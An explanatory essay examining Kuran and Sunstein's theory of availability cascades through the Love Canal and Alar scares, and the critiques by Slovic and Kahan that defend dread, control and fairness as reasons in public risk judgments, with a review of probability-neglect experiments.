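# Cultural cognition and risk-perception critiques of Cass Sunstein on public fear

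## What Kuran and Sunstein claimed about Love Canal and Alar

People often fear a hazard far more than the official estimate of its danger would suggest. Families who live beside a buried chemical dump may be desperate to leave, while the agency that tested their soil calls the danger small. Psychologists, lawyers and political scientists have argued for decades over how to explain that gap, because the explanation affects what a government should do. If the public has the facts wrong, a government that follows public opinion spends money on a minor danger when that money could have saved lives elsewhere. But the public may also be expressing a value. People may object more to a danger that a company imposed on them than to an equal danger that they chose, and a count of expected deaths doesn't reflect that difference.

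Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, is the best-known defender of the view that mistakes explain much of the gap between public and expert judgments of risk. In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), he and the economist Timur Kuran set out a theory of how such mistakes spread. They argued that a fear can grow because people repeat it. Their main examples were two American alarms, one over toxic waste at Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, and the other over Alar, a chemical that growers used on apples. Paul Slovic and Dan Kahan are among those who answered Sunstein. Slovic, a psychologist at the University of Oregon and the research institute Decision Research, holds that lay people judge hazards by qualities that experts' death counts leave out. Kahan, a law professor at Yale, holds that people form beliefs about risk that fit their view of how society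 should be ordered.

### How a fear becomes a cascade

The theory starts from bounded rationality, the idea that people reason with limited time, information and mental capacity, and so rely on shortcuts that usually work but sometimes mislead. One shortcut is the availability heuristic, which means judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Someone with several acquaintances who have AIDS will tend to overestimate how common the disease is, and someone who knows no one with it will tend to underestimate. Kuran and Sunstein accept that this may be the best method available to a person with little time and no laboratory, but they worry about where the examples come from. Most people have never tested a water sample and learn about toxic waste from newspapers, neighbours and politicians. People can also underestimate risks that the press seldom reports. In 1996, some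 500,000 collisions with deer killed 100 people in the United States, but they got little coverage and many Americans still thought of deer as harmless.

In an informational cascade, people who lack better information adopt a belief because others seem to hold it. Kuran and Sunstein illustrate this with a chain of acquaintances. Ames gives the impression that he thinks a waste dump is dangerous. Barr has doubts but drops them because of Ames. Cotton would have laughed at the idea, but takes it seriously after meeting two believers. By the time Entin hears of it, all his friends agree, and he assumes they can't all be wrong. A cascade requires people who have little reliable knowledge of their own and who differ in how readily they yield to others, because identical people would all change their minds at once. The resulting agreement may be very wide but rest on almost no reliable knowledge,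 which also makes it fragile.

In a reputational cascade, by contrast, people voice a belief, or leave it unchallenged, to win approval or avoid blame, whatever they privately think. An official who considers a chemical spill harmless may express concern about it so that nobody can call her weak on the environment. The psychologist Solomon Asch had demonstrated the strength of group pressure in an experiment that asked subjects to match lines of plainly different lengths. Many gave a wrong answer after hearing several of his confederates give it, but far fewer did so when a single confederate disagreed with the others.

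The two processes usually feed each other. Suppose two residents are sincerely alarmed about a dump, and a third, who has doubts, nods along to avoid looking callous. A fourth counts three believers and becomes truly afraid. She would have felt safe if she had heard the third resident's doubts. Kuran and Sunstein call this combination an availability cascade, a self-reinforcing process in which a belief, true or false, gains plausibility because people voice it more and more in public.

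A single event then leads to a new law roughly as follows. An event such as a canal overflowing or an aeroplane crashing makes a danger vivid. Reporters compete for the story, and newspapers that wait for confirmation lose ground to those that don't. The people most prone to worry speak first, and their worry gives the next group a reason to speak. At this stage availability entrepreneurs often step in. These are people who try to start or steer a cascade, from selfish or altruistic motives, by drawing attention to selected incidents and making frightening comparisons. Many of them, perhaps most, believe what they say. As more people express alarm, sceptics become harder to find. A resident who thought her neighbours were overreacting meets fewer people who agree, and she starts to wonder what she has missed. The burden of proof now falls on the doubters. Politicians who need votes find it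 safer to support an expensive programme than to request more research, and the legislature passes a law.

The process stops once nobody gains by changing what they say in public. The consensus can then persist after the evidence that started it no longer holds up, because anyone who comes to doubt it would be penalized for speaking up and would change little by doing so. The same facts could also have produced calm if the first reports had described a minor leak, because the people who raised the alarm would have looked foolish and kept quiet. Kuran and Sunstein use this to explain why similar countries can react differently to the same risk, as France and the United States did to nuclear power.

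### Love Canal

Between 1942 and 1953 the Hooker Chemical Company filled an abandoned waterway near the Niagara River with more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste. It covered the waste with dirt and sold the land to the Niagara Falls Board of Education for one dollar. A neighbourhood of more than 200 houses grew up there, with a school and a playground on the site of the canal. In 1976, after several unusually wet years, the canal overflowed. That year a commission monitoring the Great Lakes found the insecticide Mirex in Lake Ontario fish, and the state's environmental department named Love Canal as a major source. Local newspapers carried stories of burnt children, nauseating smells and black sludge.

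Officials did not try to reassure anyone at this point. They ordered tests, which found low levels of carcinogens in basements near the dump. Early in 1978 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) confirmed the finding and said the levels posed no threat, but lawsuits kept the residents' complaints in the news. That June a local housewife, Lois Gibbs, read about the dump in the *Niagara Falls Gazette*. She went door to door with a petition, became president of the Love Canal Homeowners Association, and urged residents to report every health problem they could think of to doctors and officials. Kuran and Sunstein present her as the episode's leading availability entrepreneur. The local health department responded with studies that had found no sign of leukaemia, but it gave out the figures without explaining them, and recipients could not understand them.

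In early August 1978 the state health commissioner, Robert Whalen, declared a public health emergency. He told residents to stay out of their basements and eat nothing from their gardens, and he asked pregnant women and children under two, twenty-five people in all, to move out temporarily. The plan frightened the residents it didn't cover. Gibbs demanded to know what the dump would do to everyone else if it could hurt a pregnant woman. Within days President Jimmy Carter also declared an emergency. Later that month Governor Hugh Carey, who was in a close race for re-election, agreed to relocate 239 families at the state's expense.

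Scientists who re-examined the evidence soon began to suggest that people had overstated the danger, and Carey softened his language, but the fear did not subside. Early in 1979 Congress heard reports of very high rates of miscarriage, nervous breakdown and urinary disease in the area. Kuran and Sunstein say the studies behind these reports were thoroughly discredited two years later, but anyone who questioned the figures at the time risked being accused of helping a cover-up. ABC broadcast *The Killing Ground*, and Gibbs and her associates planned to carry a child's coffin and an adult's coffin to the state capitol to keep the story in the news.

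In May 1980 the *New York Times* put a leaked study on its front page that reported chromosomal damage in eleven of thirty-six residents. The EPA had not yet had the study reviewed. A panel of experts that Carey had set up endorsed none of the reports of serious illness, but this had no visible effect on events. That month residents held two EPA officials hostage at the Homeowners Association's headquarters, and the next day Carter ordered the relocation of about 700 more families. Congress passed the Superfund law before the end of the year, setting aside $1.6 billion over five years to clean up abandoned waste sites. By 1994 the total had reached $13.6 billion. The EPA had been drafting such a law before the newspapers took up Love Canal, but Kuran and Sunstein consider the publicity crucial to its passage.

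Kuran and Sunstein object mainly to the money spent. They say nobody has proved that Love Canal ever posed a significant risk to anyone, and they argue that tax incentives and public information about diet and exercise could have saved tens of thousands of lives a year for much less than Superfund cost.

Kuran and Sunstein take their chronology mainly from Gibbs's memoir and *But Is It True?* (1995), a book by the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky that disputes many environmental alarms. The record supports the informational half of their theory well. Gibbs writes that neighbours who missed a meeting heard about it by word of mouth, and that little groups of people were talking and worrying everywhere. Support for the reputational half is thinner. Kuran and Sunstein think it is obvious that people at Love Canal misrepresented their beliefs, and Carey certainly had a motive to sound worried.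 But they cite no survey or private record that shows what residents or officials privately believed.

### Alar

The Alar alarm developed faster and had a clearer starting point. Growers sprayed the chemical on apples to keep them on the tree longer and improve their looks. About one per cent of Alar is UDMH, a carcinogen. In January 1989 the manufacturer, Uniroyal, was halfway through a two-year study on rats and mice. Tumours had not increased in animals given moderate amounts of Alar, but they had in those given high doses of UDMH. From these interim results the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, calculated that Alar would give cancer to several thousand preschool children, far more than the EPA estimated.

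The CBS programme *60 Minutes* broadcast the claim in front of a picture of a red apple marked with a skull and crossbones. Its presenter, Ed Bradley, called Alar the most potent cause of cancer in the food supply. Newspapers, magazines and talk shows repeated the claim, and the actress Meryl Streep founded a group called Mothers and Others for Pesticide Limits. The NRDC had planned for so many outlets to carry the message in a short time that ordinary shoppers could not avoid it, and for the story then to spread on its own. The campaigners' own description of this plan closely matches what Kuran and Sunstein later called an availability campaign.

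By the time the EPA announced that the NRDC had greatly overstated the risk, demand for apples had collapsed. Shops had cleared their shelves, and many schools had taken apples off the lunch menu. Frightened parents telephoned doctors and poison-control centres, and one caller asked whether to pour apple juice down the drain or take it to a toxic waste dump. In Washington State alone, growers lost at least $125 million in six months. The federal Department of Agriculture set aside $15 million to buy surplus fruit. In desperation, growers asked Uniroyal to withdraw Alar, and the company agreed to stop selling it in the United States before the end of 1989. The growers also sued the NRDC and *60 Minutes*, but a federal judge ruled for CBS because the growers could not prove that the broadcast was false.

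Kuran and Sunstein find the reputational pressure easiest to see in the Alar case because the supposed victims were children, and no politician wants to tell worried parents to wait for more research. They admit that growers found substitutes quickly and that future historians may judge the outcome acceptable or even happy. But they object to the method, arguing that a society should be able to replace one farm chemical with another without a panic. They add that more expensive apples might harm children's health more than Alar did, if families responded by eating less fruit, but they offer no measurements to support this conjecture.

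### Limits the authors set

Calling a fear a cascade describes how it spread but leaves open whether it was justified. Cascades can do good, and Kuran and Sunstein's examples include the struggle for black civil rights and the rise of feminism as well as McCarthyism. When complaining about second-hand smoke makes a person look petulant, nobody can change the custom alone, and a campaign that makes the harm vivid may be the only way to change it. *Story of Availability Campaigns* (2009) goes further, arguing that such campaigns can break legislative deadlock and produce measures that would have been impossible without public pressure. Social pressure can also hide a real danger if everyone who suspects it fears looking like a crank.

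A sudden public alarm is a cascade only if one person's alarm frightens others, whose alarm frightens more people in turn. If millions of people hear of one event and each independently detects a serious risk, there is no cascade, even if they all relied on the availability heuristic and even if a law results. Kuran and Sunstein classed the reaction to the 1996 crash of TWA Flight 800, which killed 230 people, as a cascade. Rumours of terrorism spread although no evidence pointed to a bomb or a missile, and officials who apparently doubted the rumours acted in public as if they believed them.

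Fear that people pick up from one another is distinct in theory from fear they form independently, but the two are hard to tell apart in practice because either can produce a fast, large public reaction. Telling them apart would require finding out who learned of the danger from whom, and what people said about it when they could speak anonymously. Love Canal residents had heard each other's stories, but some may also have found smells and sludge in their own basements, and the 1999 article does not separate these two sources of alarm.

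Kuran and Sunstein say in a footnote that their theory does not depend on the examples they selected. A reader who thinks the evidence justified the policy in one of them can reject their interpretation of that example and still accept the general argument. In another footnote, they admit that they exploit the reader's own availability heuristic by telling such vivid stories. The disclaimer about the examples protects the theory from later corrections of the history, but a general account of how beliefs spread cannot show that the people of Love Canal were wrong, which only evidence about their health could do. A few cases picked because they fit the theory so well also cannot show how often cascades lead to bad law, yet the article suggests that cascades may be the leading source of the scares that distort federal regulation.

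### From the two cases to *Laws of Fear*

Kuran and Sunstein accepted that people mind some risks more than others for reasons such as control, fairness and danger to children, and that these preferences may properly shape the law. In their view, a government need not put rules for bicycles ahead of rules for coal-fired power stations, even if the bicycle rules would save more lives. But they wanted these preferences to be reflective and based, as far as possible, on an accurate understanding of the facts. They suspected that what looks like a richer popular wisdom about risk is often a product of the distortions they had described, though they said that how often this happens is an empirical question.

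Kuran and Sunstein proposed reforms to slow the government's response until somebody had checked the claims. A congressional committee would compare risks and set priorities among them. Agencies would submit their evidence to outside reviewers and use cost-benefit analysis. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, the White House unit that oversees regulation, would gain power to set priorities and correct popular errors. A public Risk Information Site on the web would give current risk estimates that a high-school student could follow, along with polls comparing what people say anonymously with what they say under their own names. Kuran and Sunstein also leaned towards laws that let food producers sue over statements the speaker knows to be false. They thought that with these reforms, reviewers would have exposed the weakness of the NRDC's figures, though perhaps too late to save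 Alar, and Congress might have passed a smaller Superfund.

Sunstein included an abridged version of the article in his book *Risk and Reason* (2002), which repeats the verdict on Love Canal and urges reliance on expert cost-benefit analysis. Critics have held against him a sentence in the book that attributes many disagreements between experts and ordinary people to ordinary people's confusion, and Discover's *The Sunstein Also Rises* quotes it as a sign of elitism. In *Probability Neglect*, published the same year, Sunstein (2002) named the habit of reacting to how bad an outcome is with little regard to how likely it is. Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2011) reported two experiments on this habit in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*. In one, people would pay no more to remove a vividly described cancer risk from arsenic in water when the risk was ten times as large. The paper again cites Love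 Canal and Alar as examples of public overreaction, although probability neglect is a fault in individual judgment and could occur without a cascade.

*Laws of Fear* (Sunstein, 2005), based on lectures Sunstein gave at Cambridge in 2004, is the fullest statement of the programme and the one the critics attacked. It argues against the Precautionary Principle, the idea that regulators should guard against potential harms even when nobody knows whether they will occur. Sunstein calls the principle incoherent because there are risks on every side of a decision and precautions create dangers of their own. The airport security rules that followed the TWA crash had already served as an example in 1999. If they make flying slower and more expensive, more people will drive, which is deadlier than flying. The book also lists other habits of mind that misdirect fear, including a belief that nature is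 benevolent, which makes man-made processes look especially suspect. Sunstein argues that politicians and interest groups exploit all of these habits.

In place of the Precautionary Principle, Sunstein proposes a narrow Anti-Catastrophe Principle for the most serious risks and close attention to costs and benefits. He adds what he calls libertarian paternalism, which steers people towards choices that will improve their lives but leaves them free to choose otherwise. The critics cared most about who would weigh the costs and benefits. In *Fear of Democracy*, Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2005) summarise the programme as a transfer of authority to politically insulated experts who use cost-benefit analysis. They object that the fears Sunstein calls irrational express cultural values, so these experts would protect the law from factual error but also cut it off from what citizens think a good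 society looks like. They concede that this separation may be the best argument for his programme, because it would keep regulators out of a divisive contest over whose picture of society the law should endorse.

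## Whether dread, control and fairness are reasons or distortions

Slovic's case against Sunstein grew out of questionnaire research. In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr had proposed using economic data to infer how much danger a society accepts in return for a given benefit. Slovic and his colleagues preferred to ask people directly. In their research programme, the psychometric paradigm, people rate hazards on many qualities, and researchers look for the qualities that predict how risky people think each hazard is. The ratings follow a pattern, so they are not just random mistakes. The pattern could come from shared reasons or from a shared bias, and Slovic and Sunstein disagree about which.

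### What people rated

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *How safe is safe enough?*, asked seventy-six people in Oregon, recruited through the League of Women Voters, to judge thirty activities and technologies, from bicycles and vaccinations to handguns and nuclear power. Some judged how much each item benefited society and others judged its risk. Those judging risk gave the least risky item a score of 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so that 20 meant twice as risky. Participants also said how much safer each item would have to become to be acceptable.

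Everyone then rated all thirty items on nine seven-point scales:

- whether people take the risk voluntarily
- whether death comes at once or later
- how well the people exposed understand the risk
- how well science understands it
- whether skill or care can prevent harm
- whether the risk is new
- whether it kills people singly or in large numbers
- whether people can think about it calmly or feel a gut dread
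- how likely a mishap is to be fatal

No scale asked about fairness. Slovic and his colleagues added the distribution of risks and benefits in later studies.

Several of these scales measure nearly the same thing. Factor analysis combines the scales that rise and fall together across the hazards into a few composite scores, called factors. In 1978 two factors captured 80 per cent of the variation in the average ratings. Researchers came to call the first "unknown" risk, because hazards that were new, delayed in their effects and poorly understood scored high on it. They called the second "dread". In 1978 the dread score depended mostly on how likely a mishap was to be fatal, and less on gut dread and the potential to kill many people at once. Nuclear power scored far from the other hazards on both factors.

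In *What makes risk acceptable?*, Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016) repeated the study with seventy-five Americans recruited online in 2013. They found the same two factors, but lack of control was now clearly part of the dread factor, as it had been in Slovic's later studies. The average ratings of skiing and nuclear power illustrate what the dread factor measures.

| Scale, from 1 to 7 | Skiing | Nuclear power |
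|---|---|---|
| Voluntary (1) to involuntary (7) | 1.57 | 5.08 |
| Uncontrollable (1) to controllable (7) | 5.08 | 2.19 |
| Kills singly (1) to kills many at once (7) | 2.50 | 5.97 |
| Calm (1) to gut dread (7) | 2.24 | 5.28 |
| Certain not to be fatal (1) to certain to be fatal (7) | 3.83 | 5.71 |

Slovic's group also asked students, members of a service club and a small panel of professional risk assessors to assess the thirty hazards. *Perception of risk* (1987), Slovic's summary of the programme in *Science*, compares the resulting rankings. League members and students ranked nuclear power first, club members ranked it eighth, and the experts ranked it twentieth. League members ranked X-rays twenty-second, while the experts ranked them seventh. The experts also ranked surgery, swimming and electric power higher than lay people did.

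The experts' rankings closely followed the number of deaths each hazard caused in a year, but the lay rankings did not. Lay people who were asked to estimate annual deaths gave figures broadly in line with the official ones, so ignorance of the death counts doesn't fully explain the difference. Slovic concluded that the two groups meant different things by "risk". However, the 2013 instructions, which Fox-Glassman and Weber modelled closely on the originals, told participants to consider the risk of dying. A person who followed them and still put nuclear power near the top may have been thinking of a disaster that had not happened yet. An average year's deaths would not reflect such a disaster, but the person's belief about future deaths could still be wrong.

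The ratings are also weaker evidence about the separate qualities than people often assume. In 1978 perceived risk rose with gut dread and with the likelihood that a mishap would kill, but it had almost no correlation with voluntariness (0.08) or control (−0.04). When Fox-Glassman and Weber entered all nine scales into one statistical model, involuntary hazards scored as riskier, as Slovic would expect, but so did controllable ones, contrary to what he would expect. Nine overlapping scales and only thirty hazards make such separate estimates unreliable. There is good evidence that dread as a bundle of qualities goes with perceived risk, but much less, at least in these two studies, that people add a particular weight for lack of control.

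### An accident as a signal

Slovic had another reason to doubt that the number of deaths measures an event's importance. A train crash that kills many people may cause little alarm beyond the victims' families, because people already know that trains sometimes crash, but a small accident at a nuclear reactor may cause enormous alarm if people take it as a sign that worse is coming. Slovic called this the accident's signal value and found it was highest for hazards that scored high on both dread and unknown risk.

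His leading example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, which Sunstein and Zeckhauser use as a dramatic case of overreaction. A presidential commission expected the leak to cause less than one case of cancer, yet the United States started no new nuclear plants for thirty years, and the coal and oil plants built instead surely did more damage to health. In their account, the film *The China Syndrome*, which came out that month and showed a narrowly avoided catastrophe, made a disaster easy to imagine.

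On the signal interpretation, even a harmless accident can justify a much higher estimate of risk. Suppose, for illustration, that people are 90 per cent confident that a new type of reactor will have a serious accident once in 10,000 years of operation, but allow a 10 per cent chance that the designers are badly wrong and the true figure is once in 100 years. Their overall estimate of the chance of an accident in any one year is then about 1 in 900. If an accident happens in the first year and hurts nobody, the ordinary rules of probability imply that they should now be about 92 per cent confident in the worse figure, which raises the yearly chance to about 1 in 110. Their estimate has risen eightfold without any error in reasoning. One more train crash would barely change the estimate for trains, because their record is so long.

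So a count of the cancers from Three Mile Island can't show that the public overreacted. But a signal only justifies revising an estimate of the risk. Someone who now thinks reactors are eight times as dangerous still has to compare them with the coal plants that will replace them, and the objection about coal still holds at that higher estimate. A signal can also mislead if people keep treating it as news after investigators have found the cause and engineers have fixed it.

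In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn, Slovic and colleagues (1988) built signal value into a wider theory of why risks that technical experts consider minor sometimes produce strong public concern and large economic effects. They argued that a hazard interacts with psychological, social, institutional and cultural processes that can raise or lower public concern. Reporters, agencies, campaigners and neighbours pass on news of an event, each stressing some parts of it. People then respond by refusing to buy a product, suing its maker or demanding new rules. These responses have their own costs and can provoke further responses, well beyond the place where the event happened.

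Kasperson and colleagues' theory of social amplification resembles the availability cascade, since in both the public's reaction causes further reaction. Kuran and Sunstein specify the motives more exactly, but Kasperson and colleagues leave more room for the possibility that the reaction is sensible because the event gave people real information. Their theory also covers the opposite case, in which society plays down a serious danger and people don't get the protection they need. But the word "amplification" suggests that the experts' estimate was correct and the public exaggerated it, whereas Slovic holds that the estimate leaves something out.

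### From ratings to a "rival rationality"

Sunstein calls Slovic's position "rival rationality", the view that ordinary people reason about risk differently from experts and that their reasoning also deserves respect. The argument starts from the premise that risk is more than expected deaths. Even a death count requires a choice about what to divide by. If a mine doubles its output with the same workforce and the same number of fatal accidents, deaths per ton fall by half, but the miners are no safer. The owner can correctly cite deaths per ton, and the union can correctly cite deaths per miner. Choosing between these figures means deciding what matters, and an expert in accident statistics has no special authority on that. Sunstein largely accepts this premise.

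Slovic's next premise is that the public weighs the other qualities consistently. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1985), in *Behavioral Decision Theory Perspectives on Protective Behavior*, describe lay views of risk as consistent, reasonable and richer than the model most experts use. The 2013 replication gives this some support. It came thirty-five years after the original study, with different people and a very different news media, yet its ranking of the thirty hazards by risk correlated at 0.83 with the original, and its ranking by benefit at 0.91.

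But these figures are averages, and Fox-Glassman and Weber warn that averages can make individuals look more consistent than they are. On a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (everyone ranks the hazards identically), agreement among participants about risk was 0.50 in 1978 and 0.37 in 2013. Kahan's work on cultural worldviews starts from this disagreement between individuals. In 1978 people wanted the largest reductions in the risks they rated highest, but by 2013 that correlation had nearly vanished. Handguns had the highest perceived risk of all thirty items in 2013, but participants on average considered the existing level of that risk about acceptable.

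Even perfectly consistent judgments can be wrong, since a good optical illusion fools everyone in the same way. To get from "people give weight to dread" to "dread deserves weight", Slovic needs a further premise, that the qualities people respond to are legitimate concerns. He supports it mainly by pointing to the qualities themselves. Most readers will agree that it matters whether people consented to a danger, or whether those who bear it also get the benefit. It is less obvious that gut dread should count if nothing lies behind it. Slovic allows that lay people sometimes lack important information, and he concludes that experts and the public should each "respect the insights and intelligence of the other."

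### What the 1999 article had already conceded

Kuran and Sunstein had accepted much of this before the argument began. They reasoned that people want lives that are meaningful and morally satisfying as well as long. Table I of their article lists fifteen qualities of a risk, including control, voluntariness, danger to children, danger to future generations and trust in institutions. For each quality, it gives the conditions that make a risk less or more acceptable.

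Two of the table's rows appear to be reversed. The equity row lists evenly distributed risks as harder to accept than unevenly distributed ones, but according to the text just above the table, ordinary people pay special attention to risks that are "inequitably distributed". The contradiction is clear enough to treat the equity row as a slip.

The row on benefits, in which clear benefits make a risk harder to accept and invisible benefits make it easier, is very probably reversed too. Kuran and Sunstein contradict it less directly, remarking that sugar is unlikely to set off a scare because the inconvenience of giving it up is obvious. The psychometric research provides stronger evidence. In 1978 people tolerated somewhat more risk from activities they considered more beneficial, although the 2013 replication did not find this. In *The perception gap* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2012),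 Slovic reports that the public worries more about nuclear waste than most radiation experts do, and less about medical X-rays. He attributes this partly to trust in the people who manage the technology and appreciation of its direct personal benefits.

With those two rows corrected, the table still mixes different kinds of factors. Voluntariness and equity are moral considerations. Irreversibility and harm to future generations are features of the damage that a more complete count of the consequences would include. Poor understanding of the mechanism and low trust in institutions are reasons to doubt the official estimate. Heavy media coverage, which the table also lists as making a risk less acceptable, is one of the ways an availability cascade spreads, not a reason to regulate. A critic who cited the whole table as a list of public values would be claiming too much, as would a regulator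 who dismissed it all as psychology.

Kuran and Sunstein also argued that social influence can change the qualities. Whether people feel in control of a danger depends partly on what others tell them, so the same danger can seem controllable in one decade and uncontrollable in the next. This is a good reply to anyone who treats the ratings as fixed before any public alarm. The belief that nothing can be done about a hazard is a factual one, and a cascade can spread it as easily as a false belief about cancer rates. The reply has less force when applied to fairness. Residents may learn from a neighbour that a company profited from burying waste under their homes, but that doesn't weaken their complaint.

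### The evidence for probability neglect

In 2002 Sunstein responded to the idea of a rival rationality. He agreed that people care about factors that can be missed in the numbers, such as special pain or a burden that falls mainly on the poor, and he thought government should care about them too. But he doubted that different values explain most of the disagreement between experts and the public. He thought that experts often know facts that other people don't, and that probability neglect was a large part of why people fear shark attacks, terrorism or nuclear power far more than experts do. In 2006 he conceded more to Slovic.

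Probability neglect is a different error from the one behind availability cascades. People who use the availability heuristic are judging how likely something is, whereas people who neglect probability hardly consider likelihood because they are preoccupied with the outcome they imagine. Sunstein admits that the two are often hard to tell apart in practice. He also points out that strong feelings can lead people to ignore risks. Someone who loves cigarettes, herbal cures or organic food may give little thought to their dangers even when the probability of harm is not low. This is awkward for Slovic, because if strong fear reveals what people value, it is hard to see why strong feelings that make people careless should count as mere mistakes.

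In an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, whose results both Sunstein and Zeckhauser use, participants imagined facing either a $20 penalty or a short, painful but harmless electric shock, and said what they would pay to avoid it. The median offer to avoid the penalty rose from $1 when the chance was 1 per cent to $18 when it was 99 per cent. For the shock, it rose only from $7 to $10. Probability affected the offers much less when the outcome was painful than when only money was at stake.

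Sunstein tried to show the same thing with a realistic policy question. He asked eighty-three law students at the University of Chicago how much they would pay to eliminate a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. Each student saw one of two risks, 1 in 1,000,000 or 1 in 100,000, and either a plain description or one that called the cancer "very gruesome and intensely painful". They chose from a list of amounts from $0 to "$800 or more". Sunstein and Zeckhauser repeated the experiment with sixty-seven law students at Harvard in 2008. The table gives the mean amounts in dollars, with the medians in brackets.

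| Students and description | Risk of 1 in 1,000,000 | Risk of 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago, plain | 71 (25) | 194 (100) |
| Chicago, vivid | 133 (100) | 241 (100) |
| Harvard, plain | 59 (25) | 241 (100) |
| Harvard, vivid | 212 (200) | 250 (100) |

At Chicago, a tenfold increase in risk raised the average offer by 173 per cent with the plain description and by 81 per cent with the vivid one. Sunstein had predicted a smaller increase with the vivid description, but he acknowledged that the difference was not statistically significant. At Harvard, the average offer roughly quadrupled with the plain description and hardly changed with the vivid one, and the difference was highly significant.

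The Harvard groups were small, with thirteen to twenty students each. The cap on the list of amounts doesn't explain why students who read the vivid description offered about $212 for the smaller risk and only about $250 for one ten times as large. A proportionate increase would have been far above the top option, but they could still have gone up to $800. Sunstein also conceded that some students may have learned from the vivid description that this was an especially horrible death. That would be a sensible reason to pay more, but not to pay nearly the same for a risk ten times as large.

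A more serious doubt is that people respond weakly to small probabilities even when nobody has frightened them. Sunstein himself cites a study in which people offered to pay about the same for insurance whether the risk was 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 10,000,000. Few people have a feel for such numbers, especially when they see only one of them, as each student did. The arsenic experiments are therefore evidence about fear only to the extent that responses to the plain and vivid descriptions differed, and that difference was clear at one law school and uncertain at the other.

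Sunstein and Zeckhauser ran a second experiment at Harvard, asking students how much they would demand to accept a painful shock. They told the students that the shock would really go ahead if the price was low enough. For a shock that day, the median demand was $50 whether the shock was certain or had a 1 per cent chance of happening. For a shock a year later, the median was $100 if it was certain and $50 if it had a 1 per cent chance. The difference between certain and 1 per cent shocks was not statistically significant in either case. Sunstein and Zeckhauser had expected the year of waiting to add anxiety and raise the price, but it had no significant effect either. This experiment is weaker evidence than Rottenstreich and Hsee's. It had no comparison with an unemotional loss, and a few enormous demands pulled the averages far above the medians. With only twelve to twenty-three students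 in each group, it could easily have missed a real difference.

A response that barely changes with probability may also not be a mistake. Waiting for a possible shock is unpleasant in itself. Sunstein reports studies in which people's bodily arousal before a shock depended on how strong it would be and hardly at all on how likely it was. Someone who pays $7 to escape a 1 per cent chance of a shock may be paying to stop worrying, and Sunstein accepts that worry is a real loss. He and Zeckhauser compare some safety measures to the sound of police horses at night, which reassures people more than it deters criminals. Such reassurance can be worth paying for, but a government should know when it is spending money for that purpose.

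Anger is another possible explanation. In experiments by Peter Sandman and colleagues, people responded to a tenfold difference in risk when the danger came from radon, a natural gas that seeps into basements, but not when it came from nuclear waste. The outrage attached to the waste had nearly the same effect as a 4,000-fold difference in risk. Sunstein and Zeckhauser take this as more evidence of probability neglect, but they mention in a footnote that people may instead be demanding compensation for the outrage, in an amount that depends little on the probability. This is a large concession, because a family exposed to a danger without being asked has a complaint about how the company treated them, and making the danger ten times smaller doesn't make that complaint ten times smaller.

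Sunstein also argues that neglecting a probability is a mistake only when somebody knows it. When nobody can assign one, he accepts that it may make sense to concentrate on the worst case.

### Two hazards with the same expected deaths

An invented example can show which parts of a fear remain once people have the facts right. In one country, 100,000 people climb mountains for pleasure, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying in a given year. About ten die every year, in separate accidents. In the same country, a power company's dam stands above a town of 100,000 people, most of whom had no say in its construction. Engineers correctly put the chance that the dam will burst and kill everyone in the town at 1 in 10,000 each year, and everyone knows this figure is correct. The expected number of deaths is again ten a year, and each resident faces the same risk as each climber.

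A citizen who cares only about expected deaths would spend the same amount to remove either hazard, say $50 million a year, or $5 million per expected death. Another citizen would spend $120 million on the dam. She counts each expected death there double, because the residents never agreed to the risk and because losing a whole town would also destroy families, schools and everything else that might help survivors recover. That accounts for $100 million. She adds the other $20 million because she thinks the company wrongs the residents by endangering them without their consent, however small the danger.

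Now suppose engineers strengthen the dam and cut the chance of failure to 1 in 100,000 a year. The first part of her figure should fall to $10 million, because it was based on expected deaths and there are now a tenth as many. The second part can stay at $20 million, so her new total is $30 million, which still accounts for both concerns. If she still wants to spend $120 million, she could say that the whole sum was always about the wrong and that the number of expected deaths never mattered to her, but few people would say that on reflection. Otherwise she has to admit that she was responding to the picture of the drowned town. Sunstein's experiments can show that her figure didn't fall, but somebody would have to ask her to find out which explanation is true.

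The same test gives different results for each quality. Her objection to the lack of consent survives full knowledge of the odds, and so does an objection that the company's customers get the electricity while the town carries the risk. Control passes only in part. People may reasonably value being able to protect themselves, and a climber can turn back in bad weather while a resident asleep below the dam can do nothing. But a climber who believes that skill will save him from an avalanche is wrong about his chances, and correcting him should remove whatever comfort he took from that belief. Catastrophic scale passes to the extent that losing everyone at once does damage that the same number of scattered deaths would not. Gut dread is the weakest reason. Once consent, fairness, control and scale are counted separately, what remains of dread is the unpleasantness of being afraid, which is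 a real harm to the residents but might fade if they came to trust the engineers.

The parts that survive don't all require a safer dam. The company could meet much of the objection about consent and fairness by giving the town a vote on the dam's future, a share of the profits or the money to move away, none of which would change the chance that the dam will burst.

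## Which parts of the Love Canal and Alar alarms were mistaken

The families at Love Canal and the parents who stopped buying apples had several complaints, and a risk estimate can test only the first, that harm was likely. They also thought it unfair that they or their children should bear the danger while a chemical company or a fruit grower profited. They had little control over the danger, since a family could not keep fumes out of its basement and a shopper could not tell which apples a grower had sprayed. Many also distrusted the officials who told them not to worry. The complaints about fairness, control and trust can be wrong too, but showing that takes other evidence. For example, checking a resident's accusation that a health department hid something requires evidence of what its staff knew and when.

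### Where the 1999 verdict came from

Kuran and Sunstein wrote that nobody had proved a significant risk at Love Canal, and they qualified their mention of the contamination with the words "assuming it occurred." They reported that peer-reviewed follow-up studies by New York's health department had found no abnormal health trends, and that three national bodies, including the National Research Council and the American Medical Association, later supported this finding. Their footnote for all of this cites one page of a report by the American Council on Science and Health, a group that campaigns against health scares it considers unfounded.

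Kuran and Sunstein relied on Wildavsky's book for the environmental evidence. It quotes a 1982 EPA study of 6,000 samples of soil, air and groundwater, which found "no evidence of environmental contamination", and a federal health department's conclusion that the emergency zone was as habitable as comparison areas. Kuran and Sunstein therefore got the medical case secondhand, from writers who were arguing that such alarms are exaggerated.

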